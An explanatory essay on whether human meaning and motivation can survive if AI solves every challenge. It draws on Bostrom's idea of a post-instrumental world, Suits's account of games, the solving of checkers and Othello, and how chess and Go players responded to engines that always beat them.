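# Can meaning and motivation survive when AI can solve every challenge?

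## What would it mean for AI to solve every challenge, and why might that threaten meaning?

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that scarcity would end within about a century and warned that humanity would then be "deprived of its traditional purpose". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies that phrase to the present. Advances in AI have extended the worry from paid work to everything people do with effort. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in a "post-instrumental" world, where nothing practical depends on human effort.

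Suppose a retired engineer wants to get fit, redecorate her house, learn higher mathematics and help bring up her grandson. A pill could give her the body that a year of training would have given her. An AI that knows her taste could furnish the house more to her liking than she could. A device could write the mathematics into her brain, and a robotic carer could be more patient with the boy than she is and teach him better. She could still go to the gym, but it is hard to say what purpose that would serve. Bostrom uses the pill, the house and the downloaded mathematics as examples in a podcast interview, Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, where he describes a "cloud of pointlessness" hanging over such efforts. The AI that is a better parent in every respect comes up in another interview, Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025).

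### What "solvable by AI" can mean

AI in December 2026 can do part of this. It can draft, translate, write code, tutor and plan, though *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that it can also do these things badly. At its best, it reaches results that had defeated everyone. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so a person's effort still counted. No pill can yet replace exercise, and no device can put mathematical knowledge into a brain. The engineer's predicament remains a supposition about where progress leads, though Bostrom thinks nobody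 can confidently rule out that it will arrive within a few years.

The supposition is also less clear than it looks, because "AI can solve it" may describe three quite different situations.

*A solution exists.* The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of some 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that it still lacked a complete human explanation. The code is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but understanding why it is true would take much more work.

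*A machine outperforms people.* People can be outperformed and still be needed. A village needs its doctor even if the best specialist in the country is much better, because the specialist's time is limited. Likewise, people who are worse than the best AI can still change how things turn out while that AI is expensive, scarce, or barred from some places.

*Anyone can get the result for free.* The doctor's work then no longer affects who recovers, and the engineer's training no longer affects how fit she is. Bostrom's "solved world" comes close to this. Some wishes would remain unsatisfied, since two billionaires cannot both own the longest yacht in the world. But as he explains in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), wanting more would not bring people back to work if their labour could no longer buy it.

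The worry that AI threatens meaning depends mostly on AI being freely available. A machine outperforming people at some task supports this worry much less than headlines suggest, because people would still have plenty to do if AI were better than them but not freely available.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, the labour market no longer needs people. In *deep redundancy*, people's efforts are not needed for anything, including leisure activities and self-improvement.

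Even the shallow kind would cause upheaval. Schools, for example, now train children largely to become productive workers. The jobs at risk are also no longer just the ones people would be glad to lose. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares how exposed occupations are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful their holders find them, using survey figures from the pay-data company Payscale. In data from 2013, the most automatable jobs scored lower on satisfaction and meaning. In data from 2023, with language models included, that relationship had disappeared, and teachers, therapists and senior executives were exposed too. Exposure measures what machines might do and does not count jobs lost.

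Still, Bostrom regards this as the lesser problem. Some people already live well without having to work. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* lists aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired as examples of how everyone might spend their days in future. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom calls the problem of purpose after work "relatively superficial" and answers it with a culture of leisure.

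These groups all remain busy. A rich person who never needs to earn may run a charity, train for hours each week and fuss over a garden. These all take effort towards a result, and deep redundancy removes the need for that effort. Arena Magazine's review of the book highlights the uncomfortable finding that many activities people think they value for their own sake (shopping, exercise, learning, even raising children) have a large practical component. Without it, they lose some of their appeal. Friends are also useful to one another as someone to talk to or lean on, and if AI companions did this better, people would lose another way of being needed.

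Bostrom compares the practical necessities at stake, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton. They hold a human life in shape as the exoskeleton does the insect's soft parts. Nobody has yet lived without these necessities. The idle rich are the closest example, but still a distant one, because a rich person who wants to be fit still has to run.

Even deep redundancy might not be complete. Bostrom tells Bi that some people may want a human priest or politician however good the machine is, and that a relationship may matter because it is with a particular person. On this view, a child whose parent was replaced by a robot would lose something even if no one noticed. The engineer's grandson may therefore need her in a way that her house does not. People disagree about how much of a life such exceptions could fill, but the exceptions already count against the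 claim that AI could meet every challenge.

### Value, motivation and meaning

Whether effort would still have a point and whether people would still want to make an effort are different questions. They sound alike, so separating them requires a few definitions.

Something has *instrumental value* because of what it brings about, as a trip to the dentist does. It has *intrinsic value* if it is worth having or doing for its own sake. An activity can have both, like a pleasant walk to the shops to buy milk. A post-instrumental world threatens instrumental value directly, but it threatens intrinsic value only where that depends on instrumental value.

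*Intrinsic motivation* is the drive to do an activity for the interest or satisfaction it gives, without outside reward or pressure. *Felt meaning* is a person's own sense that their life or activity matters and makes sense. Both are psychological. *Objective meaning* is the meaning a life or activity really has, whatever the person feels about it. Some philosophers doubt that it exists. Those who believe in it disagree over what it consists in, and that disagreement matters a good deal to whether meaning can survive when AI can solve every challenge.

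*Agency* means setting ends for oneself and acting on them, so that what happens depends on what one does. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* divides a similar idea into five capacities: setting ends, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in shared forms of life. The paper warns that these can weaken even as essays get cleaner and services smoother. On this account, a person could have very little agency and still get excellent results, so the results would not reveal the problem.

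Motivation can survive without objective meaning. Bostrom retells a classic thought experiment about someone who spends his whole life counting the blades of grass on a college lawn. He is never bored, and in the evening he still thinks about whether the day's total beat yesterday's. He has as much intrinsic motivation as anyone could want, and presumably feels a sense of meaning too, yet most people who hear the story think something is missing from his life.

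A person can also lose intrinsic motivation for work that is still meaningful. A nurse might come to dread every shift and keep going only for the salary, while her patients still recover because of what she does. If meaning lies in the good a person brings about, her work has plenty of it, even though she has lost both her intrinsic motivation and her sense that the work matters.

Bostrom supposes that a technologically mature civilisation could easily alter minds, so that anyone who disliked being bored could switch boredom off. Motivation would then survive by design, but that would not settle whether life had meaning, since the grass counter is already motivated. Whether people would still want to act is therefore interesting mainly if their minds are roughly like those of today, while whether they would have good reason to act remains open however their minds are built.

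### The redundancy argument

With these terms in place, the worry about the retired engineer becomes a short argument:

1. Effort has a point only if it makes a difference.
2. In a post-instrumental world, AI removes the difference: whatever effort could bring about would come about as well, or better, without it.
3. So in a post-instrumental world effort has no point.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

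Premise 1 has respectable support from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory. As Hammerton summarises it, a meaningful life needs an orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world. People whose efforts are wholly redundant produce none, so they fall short. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, which amounts to denying that meaning requires making a difference. The premise also matches how some people feel. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge on the natural feeling of an ending, "in my case a loss of a principal guiding light", although Alpöge went on to call the proof a dawn for science.

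Several kinds of evidence bear on premise 1. Chess and Go players have competed for years in games that programs play better than they do, so their behaviour shows whether people still care about an activity when the best results come from elsewhere. Experiments on intrinsic motivation, difficulty and uncertainty help show what people value in an activity besides its outcome. This evidence can show that people treat effort as having a point even when it makes no practical difference, but it can't prove that they are right. A philosopher who thinks they are mistaken would then need to explain why.

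Premise 2 is partly a claim about technology. The clearest examples of challenges that machines have completed are games for which the result of perfect play has been proved. The most important example still in progress is mathematics in 2026. One objection is that challenges do not run out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that solving a problem can reveal unsuspected connections and raise questions nobody could have asked before. That seems right, but new questions give people nothing more to contribute if machines can also tackle them better and sooner. Bostrom doubts that there is an endless supply of deep discoveries. He expects science to end up studying ever smaller details, such as the gut bacteria of one species of beetle.

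Studies of people whose money has freed them from need do not test either premise directly. Their subjects have escaped the main hardship of shallow redundancy, the loss of an income, but they still live in a world where most results take effort. The studies can test a step the argument leaves out, from "effort has no point" to "people will stop wanting to make it". The grass counter shows that this step can fail. The mathematicians are also relevant to it, because some have had to decide whether to carry on.

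The argument has a conceptual weakness. "Difference" might mean a difference to the outcome, such as the house being furnished, but sometimes part of what people want is to do the thing themselves. This is clearest in games, but it is also true of running a marathon, which a person can't do by taking a taxi to the finish line.

### Games as unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of what a game is. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he identifies four elements, and golf has all of them.

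- **The goal** is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game: a ball in a cup. Suits calls this the "pre-lusory" goal, from the Latin *ludus*, game. Winning is a separate goal, since it makes sense only within the game.
- **The means** are the ones the game permits. A golfer may move the ball with a club. Someone who drops it into the cup by hand reaches the goal and has won nothing.
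- **The rules** prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Carrying the ball would be quicker, so the rules exclude it.
- **The attitude** is the player's acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible. An army that gives up a devastating weapon does so for fear of the consequences. A golfer has no such reason for leaving the ball on the grass.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He explains the attitude with a story about two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to a concert at C, and is annoyed to learn that a rule forbids the fastest route, through B. He asks Jones, who is making the same trip, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses. He has no particular interest in being at C. He is racing Robinson to get there from A without going through B, and that race would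 no longer exist if the rule were abolished.

Jones's case is a problem for premise 2, because a machine that could carry someone to C instantly would be very useful to Smith but useless to Jones. Similarly, a golfer has no need for a robot that never misses. It is just another efficient way of getting a ball into a cup, and the rules of golf already forbid the most efficient way people could think of. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for a goal that people adopt in order to have something to strive for. He suggests that people in a solved world could adopt goals that require them to use only their own human abilities. Suits went further in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) and held that people in utopia would spend their time playing games.

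A defender of the redundancy argument would reply that only the golfer's own effort can produce the golfer's own round, but nobody needed the ball in the cup to begin with, so the effort makes a difference only to something the golfer made up. This raises a sharper question about premise 1, which is whether the difference has to matter independently of anyone's decision to care about it. Suits offers part of an answer in his account of why people play. Games let people realise capacities that they seldom or never use in ordinary life. Someone who loves to race can run for a bus, but only when they are late, and nothing in ordinary life resembles a whole game of baseball. If that is why people play, they would have more reason to play in a world where ordinary life required almost none of their capacities.

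However, players want different things from a game, and AI threatens some of them more than others. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) accepts Suits's analysis for games of challenge, but not for games of make-believe, which may contain no obstacles. He then distinguishes two reasons for playing. In *achievement play*, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for rewards such as money or honour. In *striving play*, a person adopts the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle.

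Nguyen argues that people often try hard for something they do not really want. He played racquetball with his wife, and the two were evenly matched. Suppose a professional had offered free lessons to him alone. Someone who cared above all about winning should accept. Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil the games, and refusing makes sense only if winning was never the real aim. Similarly, the best moment in a party game such as Twister is when everybody falls over, but it is funny only if they were trying to stay up.

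Striving play seems promising for a post-instrumental world, since a machine's superior play does not take away anybody's struggle. But Nguyen notes that his distinction does not match the one between intrinsic and instrumental value. A person can strive for the experience itself or for something the struggle produces. Nguyen says he took up racquetball for health and enjoyment. Bostrom's fitness pill would remove the first reason but not the second.

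## Does solving a game end it?

Premise 2 of the redundancy argument is already true of a few games. Computers have proved how they end if neither player makes a mistake, so no person or machine will ever find a better result. If effort loses its point once a machine has completed a challenge, people should have stopped playing these games. This test applies to goals that people choose for themselves, but much less to work that others rely on, because nobody ever needed the result of a board game.

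### Three kinds of solution

In games like chess and checkers, both players see the whole board and luck plays no part, so every position has a fixed value (win, draw or loss) under perfect play. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) describes the three standard kinds of solution.

An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the value of the starting position but may not show how to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. Since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what that strategy is.

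A *weak* solution, like the one for checkers, includes a strategy that guarantees the result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. The strategy doesn't have to take advantage of mistakes, so a program that can always draw may miss a win when its opponent blunders.

A *strong* solution gives the value and the best move for every position that legal play can reach. One exists for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four.

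### How a computer finds a solution

The simplest way to solve a game is to work backwards from the end, as Gévay and Danner (2014) describe in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*. The computer first labels all finished positions, then works back through the earlier ones. It labels a position a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. When it can add no more labels, the remaining positions are draws.

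Checkers has far too many positions to evaluate them all, so in *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) combined two methods. Working backwards from the end of the game, they computed the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until captures led to positions in that database.

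The forward search can skip most of the game. To prove that one player can avoid losing, it has to check every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. If every position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* moves, the full tree of possibilities has about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions, but the proof needs only about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> in the best case. With ten choices per move and twenty moves, that is ten billion positions instead of a hundred billion billion.

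### What has been solved

| Game | Positions | First solved | Result of perfect play | Solution today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 765 | By hand | Draw | Strong |
| Connect Four | About 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1988 | First player wins | Strong |
| Checkers | About 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2007 | Draw | Weak |
| Othello | About 10<sup>28</sup> | 2023 | Draw | Weak |

The figure for tic-tac-toe counts rotations and reflections of a position as one. James Allen and Victor Allis solved Connect Four independently within weeks of each other, showing that the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. *Checkers Is Solved* uses an older, higher estimate of Connect Four's size, about 10<sup>14</sup> positions.

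In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a computer cluster to analyze about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares in Othello, a game in which players flip each other's discs. He concedes that the result barely qualifies as a weak solution, because the program still needs a lot of computation to find its move in some positions.

Checkers grandmasters had believed for decades that perfect play leads to a draw, and Othello experts had predicted the same for their game, so neither draw surprised them. Expecting a draw evidently hadn't stopped them from playing.

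Programs beat every human at chess and Go, but neither game has been solved, meaning nobody has proved how a perfect game would end. The number of positions in checkers is roughly the square root of the number in chess. Researchers have solved Go only on very small boards.

The Rubik's Cube has no opponent, but it too has a kind of solution. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and three colleagues proved that any of its 43 quintillion positions can be solved in at most 20 moves, and some positions need all 20.

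### Organised play before and after

There are no known records of clubs or competition entries that could show whether players left tic-tac-toe or Connect Four after they were solved. Othello's world championships began in 1977 and have continued since the proof, but three years is too little time to judge its effect. Othello players had also had time to get used to computers outplaying them, since the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match in 1997.

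Checkers has the longest record, and its great crisis came 144 years before the game was solved. In 1863 James Wyllie and Robert Martins played a 40-game match in which the same game occurred 21 times, according to *Checkers*, a guide from the world draughts federation (FMJD). *Draughts Items*, a New Zealand newspaper column, blamed this kind of monotony on caution, saying that players with something at stake kept to openings they had learned from books.

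Organisers responded by no longer letting players choose their opening moves. Scotland introduced a rule in 1890 that fixed the first two moves, and the United States extended it to three moves in 1934. Today, according to TheArticle's *Draught of Change*, someone draws a card with three opening moves from a bag, and the opponents play two games from that position, one from each side. A more drastic version also removes one piece from each side, which raises the number of possible openings to several thousand.

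The 2007 proof caused much less disruption. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007) pointed out that the American national tournament would go ahead the following week and predicted that people would "keep right on playing checkers", though the editor of a checkers publication would naturally hope so. Alexander Moiseyev, then world champion, accepted that people could no longer compete with computers and said, "It doesn't bother me." *Champion at Checkers That Cannot Lose to People* (Chang, 2007) quotes him and adds that the researchers had solved only 21 of the 156 three-move openings used in tournaments, so he may have been calm because the championship game was still partly unsolved.

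That can't be the whole explanation, because people also still compete at the solved version. Players call it "go as you please" because they choose their own opening moves. FMJD's *WCDF Women's World Championship (GAYP) 2025* (2025) lists a world championship in this version, held in Trieste eighteen years after the proof.

Organised checkers has shrunk in some places, but the decline began before 2007. In the 1990s, the Press Herald quoted a player in Portland, Maine, who expected the local game to disappear when two of its regulars died. The University of Alberta recorded 70 entrants at an American tournament in 1996, and 39 people came to a national tournament in Missouri in 2017. The Missouri event used the version with a piece removed, so the two figures don't show that participation halved. Swide, in *double jump*, reports from Missouri that the game has been losing ground since the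 invention of television, that the internet hasn't helped, and that many players have died.

An English player interviewed by The Checker Maven describes the British club scene as "virtually dead" but says the game is thriving elsewhere in Europe and on other continents. Since the proof applies everywhere, this difference is also evidence against blaming it for the decline. Still, no continuous count of checkers players seems to exist, so the proof may have driven a few people away without anyone noticing.

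### Who can carry the solution?

Chang wrote that the proof in essence "reduces checkers to the level of tic-tac-toe". That is fair for perfect players, since both games end in a draw when neither side makes a mistake. For people, the games are still very different. An adult can avoid losing at tic-tac-toe with a few simple habits, such as blocking the opponent's lines and watching for double threats. No player could memorise the checkers solution, which consists of a database and a search program. The part of the proof stored on disk contains about ten million positions, and when a game goes beyond them the program has to calculate for about two minutes to work out how to continue.

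This suggests the hypothesis that a game loses its interest for each player separately, once that player can remember the solution. It would explain why tic-tac-toe can absorb a six-year-old and bore her father, although the game has the same solution for both.

Draws between top checkers players seem to count against the idea that people kept playing the game because nobody could memorize its solution. If that were the reason, the best players should have kept beating each other, but most of their games were drawn long before the proof. Lovell (2024), in *Draughts Books of the Twentieth Century*, lists a 1910 match for the American championship with 43 draws in 50 games. A world title match in 1958 had 24 draws in 34 games, and another in 2005 had 25 in 36, according to The Checker Maven (2005).

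The hypothesis can account for some of these draws, as the 1863 match shows. Wyllie and Martins did not know the solution to checkers, but they knew one line of play that both trusted. A player needs to remember only enough to be safe against the opponents they meet, so a game can be partly spent. Drawing openings by lot revived checkers by making much of what players had memorised useless. Russian draughts, which nobody has solved, uses the same remedy. Its 2025 World Cup drew starting moves and positions from official tables of 780, according to IDF's *International Draughts-64 Competitions as part of the 2025 World Cup* (2025). Organisers evidently worry about what players can remember, whether or not a computer has solved the game.

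Other draws are hard-fought games. In June 2025 Sergio Scarpetta of Italy defended his three-move world title against Melikaya Nonyukela. He had already secured the title when he lost the last game, which left the match tied at 16–16. Pask (2025) annotated the match with the help of a checkers program in *Presenting the games of the 33rd 3-Move World Championship Checkers Match*. Two games were annulled, and 24 of the other 30 (80 per cent) were drawn, close to the 78 per cent for all title matches since 1934. Yet Pask judged 23 of the 30 games to be original to some degree and found four in which a player had missed a win. In one of them, the program found a winning move that he calls "incredibly hard to find across the board". Pask thinks powerful programs have greatly improved human play by showing how much is left to discover.

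Experts may also know less than they think. Chinook, the program Schaeffer's team built before solving checkers, helped find a mistake in an accepted piece of analysis. Discover's *the next jump in artificial intelligence* reports that dozens of experts had missed the error, which was on the third move, and that players now call it the "197-year Position".

Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player on record, fits the hypothesis less well. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts only seven losses in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. Opponents played him for a draw, he grew bored, and he once gave up the game for twelve years because he had no competition. He did not know the solution to checkers, since the program Chinook beat him twice in their 1992 match, which he won with four wins and 33 draws. His human opponents had made the game dull for him. Chinook took risks that they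 avoided, and Tinsley said that playing it made him feel young again. But he could still beat Chinook, so his reaction doesn't show how he would have felt about a machine that never loses.

The Rubik's Cube shows that a challenge can survive even when its players know how to solve it. Speedcubers, who compete to solve the cube as fast as possible, all know a method that works from any position. It typically takes them 50 to 60 moves, although 20 have been proved to be enough for any position. There are many more competitions each year now than when that limit was proved. The difficulty for speedcubers is no longer finding a solution but recognising patterns and turning the cube quickly. In one event, competitors have an hour to find the shortest solution they can, a task at which a computer easily beats them.

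So the hypothesis needs to be narrower. Knowing a game's solution removes the challenge when choosing the right move is the only hard part, as in tic-tac-toe. Where speed or physical skill matters, a person can know exactly what to do and still find it difficult. A game can also lose its challenge for someone who has never solved it, as Tinsley found.

Checkers therefore survives as a game mainly because people can't memorize the solution. The imagined device that writes mathematics into the retired engineer's brain could presumably write in the checkers solution too. She would then have to refuse it if she wanted a real game, much as a golfer has to refrain from carrying the ball to the hole.

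## Why do people keep playing chess and Go when machines always win?

Chess and Go remain unsolved, but their players face a problem that Tinsley did not, since he could still beat the program Chinook. No chess player alive could win a match against the best chess programs, known as engines. Some of these engines are free, so anyone with a phone can find out in seconds what the world champion should have played.

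### Two defeats

IBM's chess supercomputer, Deep Blue, first beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single game in February 1996. Kasparov still won that match, but he lost the 1997 rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had also helped IBM's team improve the machine's play, according to the Science Museum's *Beyond Deep Blue*.

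Engines have since improved so much that they no longer need a supercomputer to beat the best players. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>). A player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 75%, and one rated 400 points higher about 90%. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, adapted the free engine Stockfish to run on a desktop processor released in 1995, and estimated its rating at 3300, give or take 87. Kasparov's was just under 2800, so his expected score against this office computer of his own day would have been about 5%.

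Machines took longer to win at Go, in which players surround territory with stones on a 19 × 19 board. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this came a decade before many experts had thought possible. Fortune (2017) reported that by the following January an updated version had won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading players. They included Ke Jie, then the reigning champion, who also lost an official match 3–0 later that year.

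### Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the engine KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the win an encouraging sign of human capabilities, but the conditions favored Shin. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, which is traditionally given to the weaker player. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *Korean player Shin Jin-seo defeats KataGo* (2026), puts its value at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Lee and Ke had played AlphaGo without a handicap.

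Shin had an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, according to Guancha's *World number one beats AI with a two-stone handicap* (2026). But KataGo had heavily beaten other professionals who started with the same advantage, as well as Shin in the first game, so the win was harder than that figure suggests. Shin claimed only to have narrowed the gap, Kim (2026) reported in *Shin Jin-seo: I did not beat AI*.

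The handicap is more informative than the result because it gave Shin a contest he could either win or lose. Without it, he would almost certainly have lost. After narrowly winning the second game by 4.5 points, he said that a defeat would have hit him hard. The organisers had set the difficulty at roughly the right level, and that was enough to make a game against an otherwise unbeatable machine matter to him. He was also playing for 250 million won and a luxury car, so love of the struggle can't have been his only reason.

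### Who still plays?

People still care which human is best at chess, nearly three decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In late November 2026, Gukesh D of India was defending his world championship title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, and their third game ended in a draw after Sindarov ran short of time, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 3* (2026).

Far more people also seem to play chess now. A user's post on Chess.com, *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, describes record numbers of players and larger audiences and prize funds. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. That figure overstates the number of active players, since some people open several accounts and others never come back, but it is far too large to be consistent with the old prediction that computers would kill the game.

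The chess boom came more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory and had several more obvious causes than engines. Websites let people find an opponent at any hour, and popular players streamed their games. The pandemic then kept people at home, and in October 2020 Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. Netflix said 62 million households watched it in its first four weeks. These causes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Engines may have helped by giving beginners free analysis, or they may have put off people who would otherwise have played. The boom shows only that a game can attract a huge following while machines play it much better than any person.

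The evidence from Go is thinner. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, recalls that the game became even more popular in Korea after his match, but he was writing for Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer. Interest in a famous match may also fade. In Japan, the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo. No consistent set of figures seems to cover Korea, Japan and China before and after 2016, so it is unclear whether engines changed how many people play there.

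### What engines changed

The effect on how professionals play is much better documented. Go players learn standard corner sequences that should leave both sides equally well off. Generations of players had refined these by trial and error but could not measure whether they were fair. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, containing about 15 million moves. They defined a standard sequence as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and compared the popularity of these sequences before and after February 2017, when the first strong engine became publicly available.

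The old favourites quickly fell out of use. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 per cent of the total. The four most common sequences together made up between 8 and 13 per cent before engines, and their share reached 37 per cent afterwards. The chance that two sequences picked at random would be the same rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20.

The best players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most popular sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because an engine shows which move is better without explaining why, it takes a very strong player to use the advice. Their study has no comparison group of professionals without engines, but such a sudden break after 15 stable years is hard to explain any other way.

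A study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that convergence means players stopped having ideas of their own. They analysed 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, and scored each by comparing the chance of winning after it with the chance after an engine's preferred move. Scientific American reported that the quality of human decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to depart from known games earlier. Before AlphaGo, such new moves had tended to be worse than familiar ones.

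The two findings are compatible because a move can be new to the history of Go and still be the one everyone else is playing this year. Professionals now train daily with KataGo and copy its choices instead of developing a style, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Shin Jin-seo's moves match the engine's more than 37 per cent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much he copies, because some moves are obvious to any strong player and he would have played them anyway.

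People disagree about whether players understand what they copy from engines. In the discussion under *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, one contributor argues that play has improved only in the first 60 moves, where people can play memorised lines, and not in the decisive stages that follow. Another replies that the opening may be where players have the most to learn from engines. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, which nobody can prepare in the same way. Much of the contest has therefore moved to the middle of the game, and if the first contributor is right, people play that part about as well as they always did.

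The Slovak grandmaster Markoš (2026) describes a similar dependence in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, observing that chess players now hardly look for answers themselves. Some players have gained from the same change, however. An MIT Technology Review report, reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2026), gives the example of Choi Jeong, who in 2022 became the first woman to reach the final of a major international Go tournament. Players without access to the best training groups can learn from an engine stronger than anyone in them. One finalist is not enough to establish a trend, and Choi might have reached the final without an engine.

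### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. The *'AlphaGo' directory*, an online bibliography, lists an interview from that year with a headline attributing his retirement to being unable to beat AI. In 2024 he said, "I could no longer enjoy the game." bq (2024) posted the remark to a forum in *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns*, where one reader distinguished between loving Go for the chance to become the world's best player and loving it because playing with people is enjoyable. On that reading, Lee had played for the first reason, which no longer held after AlphaGo.

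This is close to Nguyen's distinction between achievement play and striving play, but it doesn't quite fit. By one ranking, Lee was only fourth in the world at the start of 2016, so he had already kept playing without being the best. He could still try to overtake the three players above him, but he had no prospect of overtaking an engine that kept improving.

Lee has also given a reason that has little to do with rank. He told MIT Technology Review that he learned Go as an art, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." smatovic (2026), in *Article*, quotes the interview, in which Lee also says that players before AI "sought something greater". If he wanted to discover truths about Go that nobody knew, his aim was closer to research than to sport. An engine can make that kind of effort redundant by finding the best move first, but players can still try to beat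 each other.

Players who care more about competing have found it easier to keep playing. A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* quotes an essay in which a top chess player denies that chess is about creating art or showing understanding: "The goal of playing chess is to win chess games." Someone with that attitude can treat an engine as equipment. Ke Jie kept competing after losing every game to AlphaGo. Kasparov played for eight more years after losing to Deep Blue, so he is exaggerating in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026) when he calls himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era.

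Lee now says the same thing. *I lost my job to AI too* (Yeon, 2026) reports that he said in an August 2026 interview that there was no need to panic. Five months earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, he told an audience at an AI company's event that people had moved from competing with AI to collaborating with it, and that it could make Go easier to learn. He may well believe this, but that doesn't mean he has recovered what he lost, because a person can accept a technology and still not want to play.

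### Why the others stay

People keep playing partly for money. Leading Go professionals earn more than $100,000 in prize money, so they have a good reason to keep competing even if they enjoy it less. But the records Choi and colleagues used contain only 1,714 professionals over 19 years, and nearly everyone else who plays chess or Go earns nothing from it. Prize money also depends on somebody wanting to watch. Sponsors still pay for contests between people, even though engines play one another in public tournaments at a higher standard than any human world championship.

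That suggests audiences prefer human players, though the evidence is indirect. Fans may follow Gukesh because he is famous or Indian, and chess federations exist to organise human events. A better test would show viewers the same game twice, labelled once as played by two people and once as played by two engines. If their interest changed with the label, they would have to care about more than the quality of the moves. No such experiment on chess or Go seems to exist.

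Beauty is a weaker explanation than Lee's remarks might suggest, because engines produce it too. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a 2025 game in which Stockfish rated its win as practically certain. Its opponent, the engine Leela, gave up its queen and set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. The columnist calls the idea beautiful and notes that people could readily see what Stockfish had missed. People who love beautiful chess now have more of it to study than ever, but that doesn't explain why they would play worse games themselves.

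Wanting to improve explains why people keep playing. Judit Polgar, the strongest female chess player in history, and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, value such pursuits for the thinking, experimenting, failing and discovering they involve. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), they worry that people will lose this experience as machines get better at producing answers. So far, engines have given ambitious players more to learn. Lee told Jang (2026), in *After AlphaGo, new human moves emerge*, that the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like heaven and earth, and that Go had shown how quickly people improve when they learn from AI.

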